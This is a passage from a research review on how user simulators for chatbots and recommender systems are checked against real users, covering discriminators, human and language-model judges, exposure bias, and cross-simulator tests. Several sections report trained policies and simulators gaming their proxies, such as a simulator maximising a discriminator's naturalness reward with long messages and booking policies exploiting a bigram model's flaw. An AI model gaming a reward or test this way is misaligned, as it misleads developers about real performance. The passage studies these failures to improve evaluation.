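The discriminator trained on the prompted simulator missed almost all of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations, but the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator was good at detecting the prompted simulator's. Meshi and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned simulator has fewer obvious faults. A discriminator trained on its output still detected it easily. A developer who tests each new simulator with an old discriminator could therefore pass one that a newly trained discriminator would easily detect.

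Session length also affects how easy it is to detect a simulator. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) simulated users of a mental health chatbot and trained a discriminator that gives a new verdict after each user message. For a simulator fine-tuned on real sessions, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.24 after the first message, 0.65 after the fifth and 0.80 after the tenth. Accuracies from studies with different session lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

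### Human judges

People can do the same test without training data. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, asked 30 college students to read 180 dialogues with a physics tutoring program. Real students took part in a quarter of the dialogues, and three simulators produced the rest. All three simulators reused answers that real students had given, so only the choice of answers was artificial. The crudest simulator chose answers at random, regardless of the tutor's question.

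The judges were right in 39% of their ratings, wrong in 32%, and said they could not tell in the other 29%. Two judges who read the same dialogue agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Some judges relied on false beliefs about how people talk: 16% expected humans to give longer answers, and 9% thought only a human would admit to not knowing something.

Their combined ratings were more informative. The judges rated real students as human 49% of the time, compared with 43% and 41% for the two better simulators and 20% for the random one. Ai and Litman had predicted this order, but only the random simulator differed significantly from the real students. The other two may have been realistic, or 45 dialogues from each may have been too few to show a difference.

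Small studies are easy to overinterpret. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that annotators labeled 64 transcripts as real or simulated with 51.6% accuracy, and concludes that people could not reliably tell them apart. With only 64 transcripts, that result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 64%.

Rating how human a session seems is a different task from telling it apart from a real one. In *UXSim*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2025) showed ten graduate students pairs of search sessions from two simulators. On average, the students rated one simulator 4.1 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 1.9. They saw no real sessions, so the ratings can't show whether the higher-rated simulator would pass for a person. Its sessions also included the simulator's written "thoughts", which logs of real searches don't normally contain.

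### Language models as judges

Human judges are expensive, so researchers often prompt a language model to judge instead. For each of 795 real conversations from four datasets, *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has six language models simulate a user with the same goal. In one test, the judge sees the real and simulated conversations in random order and picks the one in which the user sounds more human. The paper treats a simulator as indistinguishable from people if the judge picks the simulated user about half the time. In another test, the judge scores how similar the two users are, from 0 to 1.

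A judge may favor long or polite messages, or text by its own model. Hathidara and colleagues therefore add two controls: the judge compares a real conversation with itself, and a simulated conversation with itself. An unbiased judge should choose each copy half the time in the first test and give a similarity close to 1 in the second. They use the controls to rescale the share of comparisons that the simulator wins:

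calibrated score = (raw score − simulated control) ÷ (real control − simulated control),

with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits.

The controls are a useful check for inconsistent answers, but when the judge works properly, both are close to 0.5 and the rescaling formula divides by a number close to zero. The controls also cannot reveal whether the judge prefers polite users, because two copies of a conversation are equally polite.

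Changing the judge can change the conclusion. When GPT-4o played the user, GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges tended to prefer the simulated user to the real ones, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Hathidara and colleagues recommend using several judges. They also found that Claude 4 Sonnet's verdicts correlated with those of human annotators, at between 0.53 and 0.70 across the two tests. This is evidence that the judge responds to some of the same things as people, but people can be wrong about what a real user sounds like, as Ai and Litman's judges were.

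Sometimes the judge considers the simulated user more human than the real one. On a dataset of search requests with clarifying questions, Claude 4 Sonnet chose users simulated by the same model over real users in 62% of comparisons. This rose to 84% when the simulator received only a short topic phrase instead of a full description of the user's goal. A judge that chooses the simulated user so consistently can tell the two apart but mislabels them. *MIMESIS* (2026) therefore reports how far the judge's accuracy is from 50% in either direction.

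Hathidara and colleagues also found a tension between realism and diversity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest realism scores on every dataset. But all six models used a less varied vocabulary than real users on one set of search requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet used a more varied vocabulary than real users on another. The judge's realism score therefore does not reliably indicate whether simulated users' vocabulary is as varied as real users'.

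A judge that reads one pair at a time also cannot tell that the simulated users are all alike. If a simulator repeated the same real conversation every time, each copy would look authentic, but the total variation distance from real users would be close to 1. A trained discriminator would soon learn to recognize the repeated conversation.

### Does the difference matter?

The total variation distance gives every difference the same weight, whether or not it matters for the purpose of the simulation. If simulated shoppers write "I would like" where real ones write "looking for", a discriminator could use the phrases to separate them almost perfectly. The difference matters only if the system under test responds differently to the two phrases, as a search engine that matches exact words might.

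Some differences between real and simulated sessions come from the assistant rather than the simulator. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, the real and simulated users talked to different assistants. When the discriminator could read the assistants' messages, it separated the two groups perfectly because the assistants had different styles. The researchers therefore gave it only the users' messages, but these can still reflect differences between the assistants, since users respond to what the assistants write.

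Restricting the discriminator's input can also show whether real and simulated sessions differ in more than wording. Mehri and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each of their 24 simulators. Each classifier received embedded descriptions of user behavior, which leave out the topic, instead of the conversations themselves. They used equal numbers of real and simulated conversations and averaged the results over five random train-test splits.

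The linear classifier's accuracy ranged from 90.9% for UserLM-8b on coding to 99.6% for Qwen3.5-2B on writing. Because the classes were equal in size, the lowest figure implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82 between the embedded descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest divergence on coding when Mehri and colleagues compared clusters of behavior, but the classifier still distinguished its conversations from real ones with 96.4% accuracy. The classifier can use differences within each of the 500 clusters, which the cluster comparison discards.

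These results make it unlikely that vocabulary is the only difference, but they do not show how much the other differences matter, because the descriptions include communication style, such as tone and politeness. Mehri and colleagues could retrain the classifier without that part to see how far the accuracy falls. They also do not report how well the classifier can separate real users of two different assistants, which would show how much of the accuracy is due to the change of assistant.

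*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) restricts the discriminator further, to 19 numbers calculated from the user's messages. They include the number of words per turn, how much identifying information the user gives early on, and how often the user objects or asks for clarification. A developer can choose such features to suit the purpose. For the shop that wants an assistant to ask several questions before showing any shoes, the features might be how many questions the customer answers, how much they reveal without being asked, and after which question they leave.

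A classifier given only a few relevant features needs less data to approach the best possible accuracy than one given raw text, so its failure to detect the simulator is stronger evidence that simulated sessions resemble real ones. The tester can check the classifier's strength by giving it a simulator with a known fault, such as one that never leaves early. If the classifier misses that simulator too, its failure to detect the original is only weak evidence of a resemblance. Even a strong classifier can only compare the features it receives, and the shop might have left out something important.

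### When the simulator has trained against the discriminator

A discriminator's output can also serve as a reward for training a simulator. In this adversarial training, the simulator learns to write messages that the discriminator labels as human. Afterward, a good score from that discriminator is no longer independent evidence of realism, because the simulator may have raised its score by becoming more like a person or by learning to exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

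*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* first trained a simulator against a fixed discriminator. Within 75 training steps, the simulator earned the maximum reward for naturalness by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. A new discriminator trained on this simulator's conversations gave them an average probability of 0.8% of being real, compared with 6.6% for a simulator trained without any reward for naturalness. Training against the fixed discriminator had therefore made the conversations easier to tell from real ones.

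For their final simulator, UserLM-2.0, the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. They then tested the simulator with a new discriminator trained on the simulator's conversations, a general discriminator trained on many simulators, and Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. The table gives the average score on each test, where higher means more human-like.

| User | New discriminator | General discriminator | Pangram |
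|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 25.3% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| After adversarial training (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4% | 36.1% | 59.2% |
| Real users | 96.4% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Pangram's scores suggest that the simulator became more realistic, while the other two tests suggest the opposite. The training also rewarded the simulator for mentioning every part of its task, which may explain some of the decline. The researchers count a conversation as natural if at least one of the three scores reaches 50%, and by that rule the natural share rose from 68.2% to 71.8%. The share would have fallen under a rule that required a pass on the new discriminator, if pass rates followed the average scores.

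Zhu and colleagues carried out three rounds of adversarial training and trained a new discriminator in each. They showed members of their team 100 pairs of sessions for each simulator and asked which session was real. The judges' accuracy fell from 67% before adversarial training to 55% after the third round, which is within the range expected from guessing. The discriminator trained on the final simulator still did better than chance, so human judgments alone would have made the simulator seem more realistic than it was. After ten messages, the discriminator's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the truth, down from 0.80.

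A fair test requires at least training a new discriminator after the last round, as Zhu and colleagues did. A new discriminator with a different design is better still, because discriminators of the same design may miss the same faults. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used its 19-feature discriminator to select instructions for simulated users and warns that this could exploit "the classifier's blind spots". As a safeguard, it adds a second score that penalizes simulated users whose features are far from those of any real user. This score uses the same 19 features, so it can't catch a fault that none of them measures. People who judged the conversations without knowing their source also labeled users simulated with the selected instructions human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the original simulated users.

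## How are simulated users of recommender systems checked against logs?

A recommender's log records what the system showed and what the user did next. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a log from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with twelve kinds of feedback on each video, including clicks, likes and viewing time. A shop's log would also contain purchases. Skipped items are recorded as shown but not clicked.

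The log has no reactions to items that the recommender never showed. Yahoo!R3, a widely used dataset, contains 311,704 ratings of 1,000 items by 15,400 people, or 2% of the possible person-item pairs. Tian and Ekstrand (2020) point out in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* that the missing pairs include the most novel recommendations, since users had never come across those items.

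### Exposure bias

Suppose a video app shows horror clips only to horror fans, who click on them 40% of the time. A simulator fitted to the app's log will predict a 40% click rate for horror clips. That prediction will be accurate on a held-out part of the log, because the viewers there are also horror fans.

Now the developer wants to try a recommender that shows horror clips to everyone. If fans are a tenth of all users, and the others would click 2% of the time, the real rate will be

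0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

The simulator still predicts 40%, about seven times too much. This error, called exposure bias, arises because the log contains only reactions to what the old recommender showed each user. Adding data on who is a fan would not solve the problem, because the log has no examples of how anyone else reacts to horror.

### Virtual Taobao

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) simulated the customers of Taobao, one of the largest online shops. A customer searches, the search engine sorts the matching products and shows a page of them, and the customer buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The researchers wanted to train a better sorting policy by reinforcement learning without showing real people many bad pages.

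The researchers logged about 400 million records by running a random policy on part of Taobao's live traffic. They then built the simulator in two steps.

To generate customers and their search requests, they trained a generator against a discriminator, a setup called a generative adversarial network. An ordinary network of this kind mostly produced the commonest customers. They therefore trained the generator to maximize

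*D* + α*H* − β KL(generated types ‖ real types),

where *D* is the discriminator's score for a generated customer and *H* is the entropy of the customer types, which is higher when the types are more varied. The last term is the KL divergence between generated and real types. Both weights, α and β, were 1.

Shi and colleagues used adversarial training again to model how customers behave, this time with a discriminator that compared simulated sequences of actions with logged ones. They also trained a simulated search engine to imitate Taobao's at the same time. They reasoned that a simulated customer trained with a single fixed engine might behave wrongly once the engine changed, and that joint training would help it generalize. The simulated customer's decision depends on its own features, the page number and the engine's action, which is a vector of numbers. Its input does not include any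 products.

They next generated a million simulated customers and compared them with Taobao's real ones. The proportions were similar for eight categories of request, three levels of purchasing power and one further customer feature. The purchase rate, defined as the share of result pages that led to a purchase, also varied with these features much as it did on Taobao. When they divided a day into twelve parts and built a simulator from each, the simulated purchase rate followed the real one through the day. But these comparisons used the same random policy that was running when the log was recorded, so they give no evidence about how simulated customers react to another policy.

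Shi and colleagues found that Virtual Taobao was more accurate when the policy running in it resembled the historical one. This seriously limits the simulator's usefulness, because a policy that resembles the old one can bring little improvement. They also found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily overfit the simulator, producing a policy that did well in Virtual Taobao but poorly on the real site. The algorithm probably exploited the simulator's errors, as the flight-booking systems did when they learned to ask for everything at once. Such errors are most likely where the log has few records.

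An obvious remedy is to penalize policies for moving away from the historical one, but a developer often has only the log and not the policy itself. Shi and colleagues noticed that most of the logged action vectors were short, and so they reduced the reward for long ones. They call this the action norm constraint:

*r*′ = *r* / (1 + ρ max(‖*a*‖ − μ, 0)).

*r* is the original reward (1 for a purchase, 0 otherwise), ‖*a*‖ is the length of the action vector, μ is the length at which the penalty begins, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. They used μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, so a purchase earns 1 after an action of length 0.01 but 0.5 after one of length 1.01. The learner can still choose unusual actions if the simulated gain outweighs the penalty.

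Vector length is a rough measure of familiarity, since a short vector can still be unlike anything in the log. But on the real site, the policy trained with the constraint always led to more sales than the one trained without it, in both value and number of items.

Shi and colleagues compared the constrained policy, which was trained in Virtual Taobao, with two policies fitted directly to the log by supervised learning. On the real site, the constrained policy had a purchase rate of 0.101, compared with 0.096 and 0.098 for the other two, and its revenue was more than 2% higher. This is good evidence that the simulator was useful for training, but weaker evidence that the simulated customers were accurate, because the researchers did not compare these purchase rates with the ones Virtual Taobao predicted for the same policies.

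### Logs with randomly chosen items

Logs allow a stronger check if the system sometimes chose items at random, because they then include reactions to items that the usual policy would not have shown. In the horror example, randomly showing a few horror clips to other users would reveal that those users click on them 2% of the time.

KuaiRand is the largest public log of this kind with user identities. For about two weeks in 2022, each time Kuaishou's recommender made a list for one of the chosen users, there was a fixed probability that the researchers would replace one video in it with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about this. The published log has 1,186,059 random insertions across 27,285 users, or about 43 per user, along with 322 million ordinary recommendations.

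The selection of users and videos limits what this log can test. The researchers started with more than 200,000 users and removed everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos. Every list had the same chance of including a random video, so the remaining users were probably the heaviest users. The ordinary recommendations cover 32 million videos, so the random pool is a tiny part of what Kuaishou offers.

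*When Category Means Move* (2026) points out that KuaiRand's randomization happened within lists and that no separate group of users received a random feed. The dataset can therefore show how someone reacts to one unexpected video in a feed that otherwise suits them, but not how they would react to an hour of unsuitable videos, when they might close the app.

Random data also don't guarantee a good simulator. Researchers built KuaiSim, a simulator of Kuaishou's users, from KuaiRand. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that in its version of KuaiSim, clicks varied little between simulated users, although likes depended more on personal taste. A recommender that learns only from such clicks would gain little from personalizing its recommendations.

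### A simulator corrected for exposure bias

Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, used ratings of randomly chosen items to measure how much exposure bias damages a simulator. In the Yahoo!R3 dataset, 24.6% of the ordinary ratings are 5 out of 5, because people tend to rate what they like. When 5,400 of the users rated ten randomly chosen items each, only 2.6% of the ratings were 5. A simulator fitted to the ordinary ratings will therefore produce users who rate items too highly.

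Their correction, called inverse propensity scoring, gives each observation a weight of one divided by the probability that it would enter the log. To see how it works, suppose the video app has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are horror fans, and shows a horror clip to half of the fans and 1% of the others. Of the 5,000 fans who see it, 2,000 click, and of the 900 others, 18 click. The raw click rate is 2,018 ÷ 5,900 = 34%. The corrected rate is

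(2,000 ÷ 0.5 + 18 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 100,000 = 5.8%,

which is the right answer. The price is greater sensitivity to chance, since each click by a non-fan now counts a hundred times. If 27 of them had happened to click instead of 18, the estimate would have been 6.7%. And if the app never shows the clip to non-fans, no weight can replace the missing reactions.

Huang and colleagues built two simulators from the same ordinary ratings, one with the correction and one without. Each simulator predicts how a user would rate every item, and the simulated user clicks on a recommended item if its predicted rating is above 3. They then measured how often these clicks and skips were correct for random items. In Coat, a smaller dataset, 290 people each rated 24 items they chose and 16 random ones. The artificial dataset has known ratings and a strong bias toward liked items.

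| Dataset | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!R3 | 76.1% | 88.9% |
| Coat | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Artificial | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The correction helped a lot on Yahoo!R3 but not at all on Coat. But accuracy is a poor measure when clicks are rare. In the artificial dataset, only 8.8% of the true ratings are above 3, so a simulated user who never clicked would be 91.2% accurate, better than either simulator.

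A second test avoids this problem by comparing the policies that the simulators produce. Huang and colleagues trained one recommender in each simulator, then ran both recommenders in a third simulator built from ratings of random items. The recommender trained in the uncorrected simulator got more clicks during training, but the one trained in the corrected simulator did better in the third simulator in three of four comparisons. In those three, a developer relying on clicks during training would have chosen the worse recommender. In the fourth, the recommenders could choose only among the few random items that each Yahoo user had rated, and there was no clear difference.

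When the bias in the artificial data was mild, the correction made the recommender worse over ten recommendations, probably because of the extra noise. The third simulator also only approximates real users. For Yahoo!R3, it is based on 54,000 ratings, which cover 1% of the possible user-item pairs, and in some tests a model filled in the rest.

### Data in which users saw nearly everything

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, collected reactions for 99.6% of the possible pairs between 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos. They chose users and videos that had many views in common, then changed the recommendation rule for 15 days so that these users would see the videos they had missed. Most of the remaining 0.4% of pairs are missing because some users had blocked certain authors.

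Researchers can delete reactions from such data to see how this affects a simulator. Gao and colleagues kept 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the data, and built simulated users from what was left. With these users, they ranked eight conversational recommenders, which can either suggest ten videos or ask whether the user wants a certain kind, such as sports. They treated the ranking from the complete data as correct.

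The ranking of recommenders hardly changed when each simulated user wanted one particular video, but it changed considerably when users would accept any video they liked, even if the deletions were random. These users answer "yes" to sports if at least one of their liked videos is about sports. Deleting data removes some of their liked videos, so they answer "no" more often, and recommenders that ask many questions look worse than they are.

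Developers often fill gaps in a log with a model's predictions. Gao and colleagues did the same and counted how often a recommender's rank was wrong. Each number in the table is a total across eight recommenders and nine amounts of data, so the maximum is 72.

| Data kept | Wrong ranks by success rate | After filling gaps | Wrong ranks by number of turns | After filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
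| At random | 28 | 26 | 44 | 60 |
| Mostly popular videos | 41 | 38 | 62 | 63 |
| Mostly well-liked videos | 34 | 34 | 58 | 59 |

Filling the gaps barely helped with success rates, and with random data it made the ranking by number of turns much worse. Some of these errors are small, because a rank counts as wrong even if it is off by one place, and the recommenders needed similar numbers of turns.

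The complete data favor popular videos because the researchers chose videos with many views, as they acknowledge. They found no significant difference between their users and Kuaishou's whole population on six features, but the p-values for two features were below 7%, close to their 5% threshold. They counted a video as liked only if the user watched it for more than twice its length. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) also tries a threshold of 85% of the length, which many more videos would pass.

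### Language models as users of recommenders

Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, surveyed research on recommenders with language-model agents and found that the share of papers using the agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. Researchers compare these simulated users with several kinds of real data, and some comparisons give stronger evidence than others.

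Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *SimUSER*, gave GPT-4o-mini a person's past ratings and a personality, age and occupation inferred from them. One test presented each of 1,000 simulated users with 20 items and asked which ones the real person had interacted with. When half of the items were correct, SimUSER was right about 79% of films, compared with 69% for the earlier simulator Agent4Rec. When only a tenth were correct, its accuracy was 68%, although rejecting every film would have given 90%. (The precision and recall reported for this harder test, 84% and 35%, would imply an accuracy of about 93%, so the figures do not fit together.)

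This test treats every film that a person has not rated as one they would reject. The person would have enjoyed some of those films but never came across them, so the test marks a simulator wrong for correctly picking them. Bougie and Watanabe therefore ran another test with items that real users had been shown but ignored. SimUSER's choices were about 5% less consistent with real users' choices than in a similar test with random items, and the drop was larger for the two older simulators.

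On a scale from 1 to 5, SimUSER's predicted film ratings had a root mean square error of 0.50 against real ratings, compared with 0.76 for Agent4Rec. The real ratings cover only films that people had chosen to rate, so errors on other films could still be large. Errors also rose for films that the language model did not seem to know, which suggests that some of the accuracy comes from what it had read about famous films.

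Predicting what users do with each item in their feed is a harder test. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on the histories of 200 Kuaishou users and tested them on 200 others. The models had to predict, for example, whether a user would like or share a video and how long they would watch it. Language models tend to predict too many likes and other positive actions. Training the models to reason about the user's recent interests and fatigue before answering reduced this excess. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the average score over all tasks rose from 30.8 to 41.4 out of 100, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 40.5.

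For likes and similar actions on videos, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 17 to 30. If precision and recall were both 30%, seven in ten predicted actions would not have happened, and the model would have missed seven in ten real ones. The log includes videos that users ignored, which makes the test more informative than one with unrated films. But Kuaishou's recommender had selected all of these videos for the user, and every prediction started from the user's real history.

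Comparisons with live tests come closer to what developers need. Bougie and Watanabe used SimUSER to estimate how many pages users would visit in each of 55 A/B tests of food recommendations. Its estimates had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those of two older simulators. Selecting a recommender's settings with SimUSER raised the average number of pages visited from 3.21 to 3.87, while selecting them with a standard offline score raised it to 3.26.

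A rank correlation does not show whether the predicted differences are the right size. *UserArena* (2026) checks this against one A/B test, in which a shop compared two ways of ranking products. Each simulator supplied 10,000 users, half for each ranking. The table shows the simulated difference in click-through rate divided by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

| Simulator | Simulated difference ÷ real difference |
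|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| OPTD | 0.713 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.004 |

All eight simulators favored the right ranking, but GPT-6-Luna predicted more than twice the real gain and Qwen3.5-2B predicted almost no gain. OPTD was the most accurate, but the test used only one pair of rankings, so OPTD may be the most accurate in general or may just have suited this test.

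*Mirroring Users* (2025) measures how useful a simulated user is for training a recommender, rather than how closely it resembles real users. The researchers trained a recommender on real data, showed its suggestions to a simulated user, and retrained the recommender with the simulated reactions added to the data. Its recommendations of films and games improved on all three accuracy measures. The simulated reactions must therefore have contained some useful information, but they could still be wrong about how often people click.

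### Is a good simulator as hard to build as a good recommender?

Some critics doubt that simulating users makes sense. They argue that if a developer could predict how every user would react to every item, the recommender could show the items with the best predicted reactions. A simulator good enough to test the recommender would then be at least as hard to build as the recommender itself.

Researchers usually defend simulators on the grounds that live tests are difficult to run. Gao and colleagues, who collected the KuaiRand dataset, note that live tests take time and money and can drive users away. Shi and colleagues could compare only two policies at once on Taobao. In *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) conclude that simulation is preferable to other substitutes for live tests, because simple accuracy scores often correlate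 poorly with live results and statistical corrections of the log depend on assumptions that real systems do not meet.

These arguments explain why developers want simulators, but not why a simulator should be accurate. A better answer to the objection is that recommending and simulating are different tasks. A recommender has to choose well for each person within a fraction of a second, while a simulator can be slow and, for many purposes, only has to be right on average. A developer who knows how users react to each page also still has to work out which sequence of pages is best, just as someone who knows the rules of chess still has to learn to play well.

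The objection is strongest when the simulator and the recommender are trained on the same log, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. A recommender trained on the horror fans' clicks would predict a 40% click rate for everyone, and simulated users fitted to those clicks would click at that rate, making the prediction look correct. A developer with data from randomly shown items can reduce this risk by using it to build or test the simulator and keeping it out of the recommender's training data.

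## Do results with simulated users predict results with real users?

A developer comparing two assistants may not care whether simulated users write like people, as long as each assistant scores about the same with simulated users as with real ones. To check this, the developer needs results from both kinds of users for the same assistant.

### Comparing scores instead of behavior

Williams (2007), in *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, argued that it was unclear how to measure realism and that a simulator's purpose is to predict how a system will perform with a given population of users. His method starts with the developer writing a function to score each dialogue. His example is a telephone service at AT&T's research lab that connects callers to colleagues by name. A dialogue gains 20 points for a transfer to the right person and loses 20 if the service picks the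 wrong person or hangs up. It also loses 1 point for each system turn and 5 if the caller gives up after the first turn. One dialogue, in which the caller had to correct a misheard name before getting through, took six turns and scored 14.

The tester then compares the spread of scores in real and simulated dialogues. Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*N*</sub> be the scores of *N* real dialogues. *F*<sub>real</sub>(*x*) is the share of real dialogues that scored below *x*, plus half the share that scored exactly *x*, and *F*<sub>sim</sub>(*x*) is the same for simulated dialogues. The normalized Cramér–von Mises divergence is

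*D* = √[ 12*N*/(4*N*² − 1) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*F*<sub>real</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *F*<sub>sim</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*))² ].

The fraction scales *D* to run from 0 to 1. *D* equals 1 if, for example, every simulated dialogue scores higher than every real one. Suppose four real calls score −8, 14, 16 and 17, while half the simulated calls score 16 and the other half score 17. At the four real scores, *F*<sub>real</sub> is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and *F*<sub>sim</sub> is 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The squared gaps add to 0.3125, so *D* = √(48/63 × 0.3125) = 0.49.

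Williams had 468 calls from 40 people. He built simulators from 320 of them and tested the simulators on the other 148, which came from different callers. One simulated caller followed hand-written rules, always cooperated and never hung up. Another gave each type of response as often as callers did in the training calls. For example, when asked for a name, it gave a first and last name 69% of the time and hung up 9% of the time. Williams paired each simulated caller with a simulated speech recognizer that either made no errors or made them as often as the real one. Each pair produced 1,000 dialogues.

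| Dialogues compared with the 148 test calls | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Rule-based caller, no recognition errors | 0.36 |
| Data-based caller, no recognition errors | 0.21 |
| Rule-based caller, recognition errors | 0.20 |
| Data-based caller, recognition errors | 0.067 |
| Real training calls | 0.098 |

The simulators that Williams had designed to be the best and the worst had the lowest and highest divergence, respectively. Adding recognition errors helped about as much as making the caller more realistic, so a good prediction here depended on more than the caller's behavior. The best simulator's divergence is below the human baseline in the last row, but that could be due to chance.

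Williams tested how large the difference in divergence between two simulators must be to rank them reliably. The test generated random score distributions for a user population and two simulators, then checked how often a sample put the simulators in the right order. The table shows the difference needed to be 90% or 95% sure of the order, with 1,000 dialogues from each simulator.

| Real dialogues | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
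|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference needed to be 90% sure | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Difference needed to be 95% sure | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Based on the figures for 100 dialogues, the best and worst of the four simulators differ reliably from the other two, but we can't tell whether 0.20 is better than 0.21.

Two sets of dialogues can have the same scores for different reasons, since a failure and a few extra turns both lower the score. Williams accepts this because the scoring function reflects what the developer cares about. A more serious limitation is that the method needs real dialogues with the system under test. A developer with such dialogues already knows how the system performs, and usually wants the simulator for the next version. Williams admits that in theory the result does not extend to a new system. He still expects that, other things being equal,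 a simulator that predicts one system's scores better will probably predict another's better too, but he did not test this.

### Training and testing on the same simulator

Developers often train a policy on a simulator and then report how well it does with the same simulator. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) investigated how misleading this can be in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They used the 697 travel-booking dialogues and three user models (bigram, Levin and Pietquin) described earlier, and trained a flight-booking policy on each model.

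The policies had to obtain an origin, destination, date and time. For the evaluation, a dialogue earned 25 points for each detail the system obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, and lost 1 point for every system action. The policy trained on the crude bigram model scored 129.9 with that model but only 62.9 with the more realistic Pietquin model. The best of the four hand-built systems had scored 108.2 with real callers.

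The policy had exploited a flaw in the bigram model. Booking systems sometimes confirm a detail in passing, as in "flying to Boston", and usually ask a question in the same turn. In the log, callers often replied to such turns, but the bigram model could not learn that they were answering the question. Its simulated travelers therefore replied even when the system only mentioned Boston. The policy learned to make such remarks without asking anything. The Pietquin model's travelers seldom responded to these remarks, particularly when the detail was correct, so the system wasted several turns waiting.

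Policies trained on the two better models also did well with the bigram model. All three policies scored about the same with it, so a developer who tested only on the bigram model would have seen little difference between them.

A policy may score high on its training simulator only because it has adapted to that simulator's faults, as happened in Virtual Taobao. Testing on a second simulator can reveal this only if the second one does not share those faults. All three models produced the endlessly patient travelers mentioned in the first section, and all three policies opened by asking for everything at once, so comparing these models could not have revealed that fault.

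Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also used only real dialogues to check whether those in which the system's actions agreed more closely with a learned policy had scored higher. The correlation between agreement and score was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. They call 0.16 statistically insignificant, but their threshold of 0.195 fits a sample of about 100, not the 643 dialogues they used. The order is encouraging, but callers who were easy to serve might have raised both the agreement and the score. The hand-built systems also asked for at most 43% of the missing details at a time, so the log contains little evidence about a policy that asks for nearly all of them at once.

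Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) added the missing comparison with people in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*. They built six simulated users for a restaurant-booking task. Three used hand-written rules to decide what to say next, and three learned how to decide from data. Their wording also varied, coming from templates, real users' sentences or a text-generation model. The researchers trained one booking system on each simulator, tested every system on all six, and had 100 crowd workers try each system. A partly solved problem counted as half a success.

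| Simulator used for training | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problems solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Rules, real sentences | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated text | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, real sentences | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, all in one model | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

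Six systems make 15 pairs. When the systems are ranked by success with the simulator each was trained on, only 8 pairs are in the same order as in the results with people, hardly better than chance. Ranking by average success with all six simulators matches the human order for 13 pairs, and the ranking doesn't change when each system's own training simulator is left out of its average. The human results are uncertain by 5 to 7 points either way, so some of the pairs may really be ties.

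The averages are 15 to 25 points too low for the systems trained on learned simulators. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators seldom asked whether anything else was on offer, while the rule-based ones asked more often. Systems trained on learned simulators had little practice with that question and did badly when a rule-based simulator asked it. The crowd workers' results suggest that such differences between simulators mattered less with people.

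Researchers have since used cross-simulator tests on language models. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing model as the simulated user. The assistant earned more reward with that simulator, but people did not prefer it to the untrained one. Tests with other simulators also showed no improvement, and they cost much less than the test with people. *MIMESIS* trained agents in eight environments and tested them with nine user models not used in training. Agents trained with its own simulator outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine. This is good evidence that the agents had not just adapted to one simulator, but the nine user models could still share faults that people do not have.

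### Customer-service agents with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared simulators with people on τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents. The agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or an online shop, and a language model normally plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or return an air purifier. At the end, a program checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the correct state.

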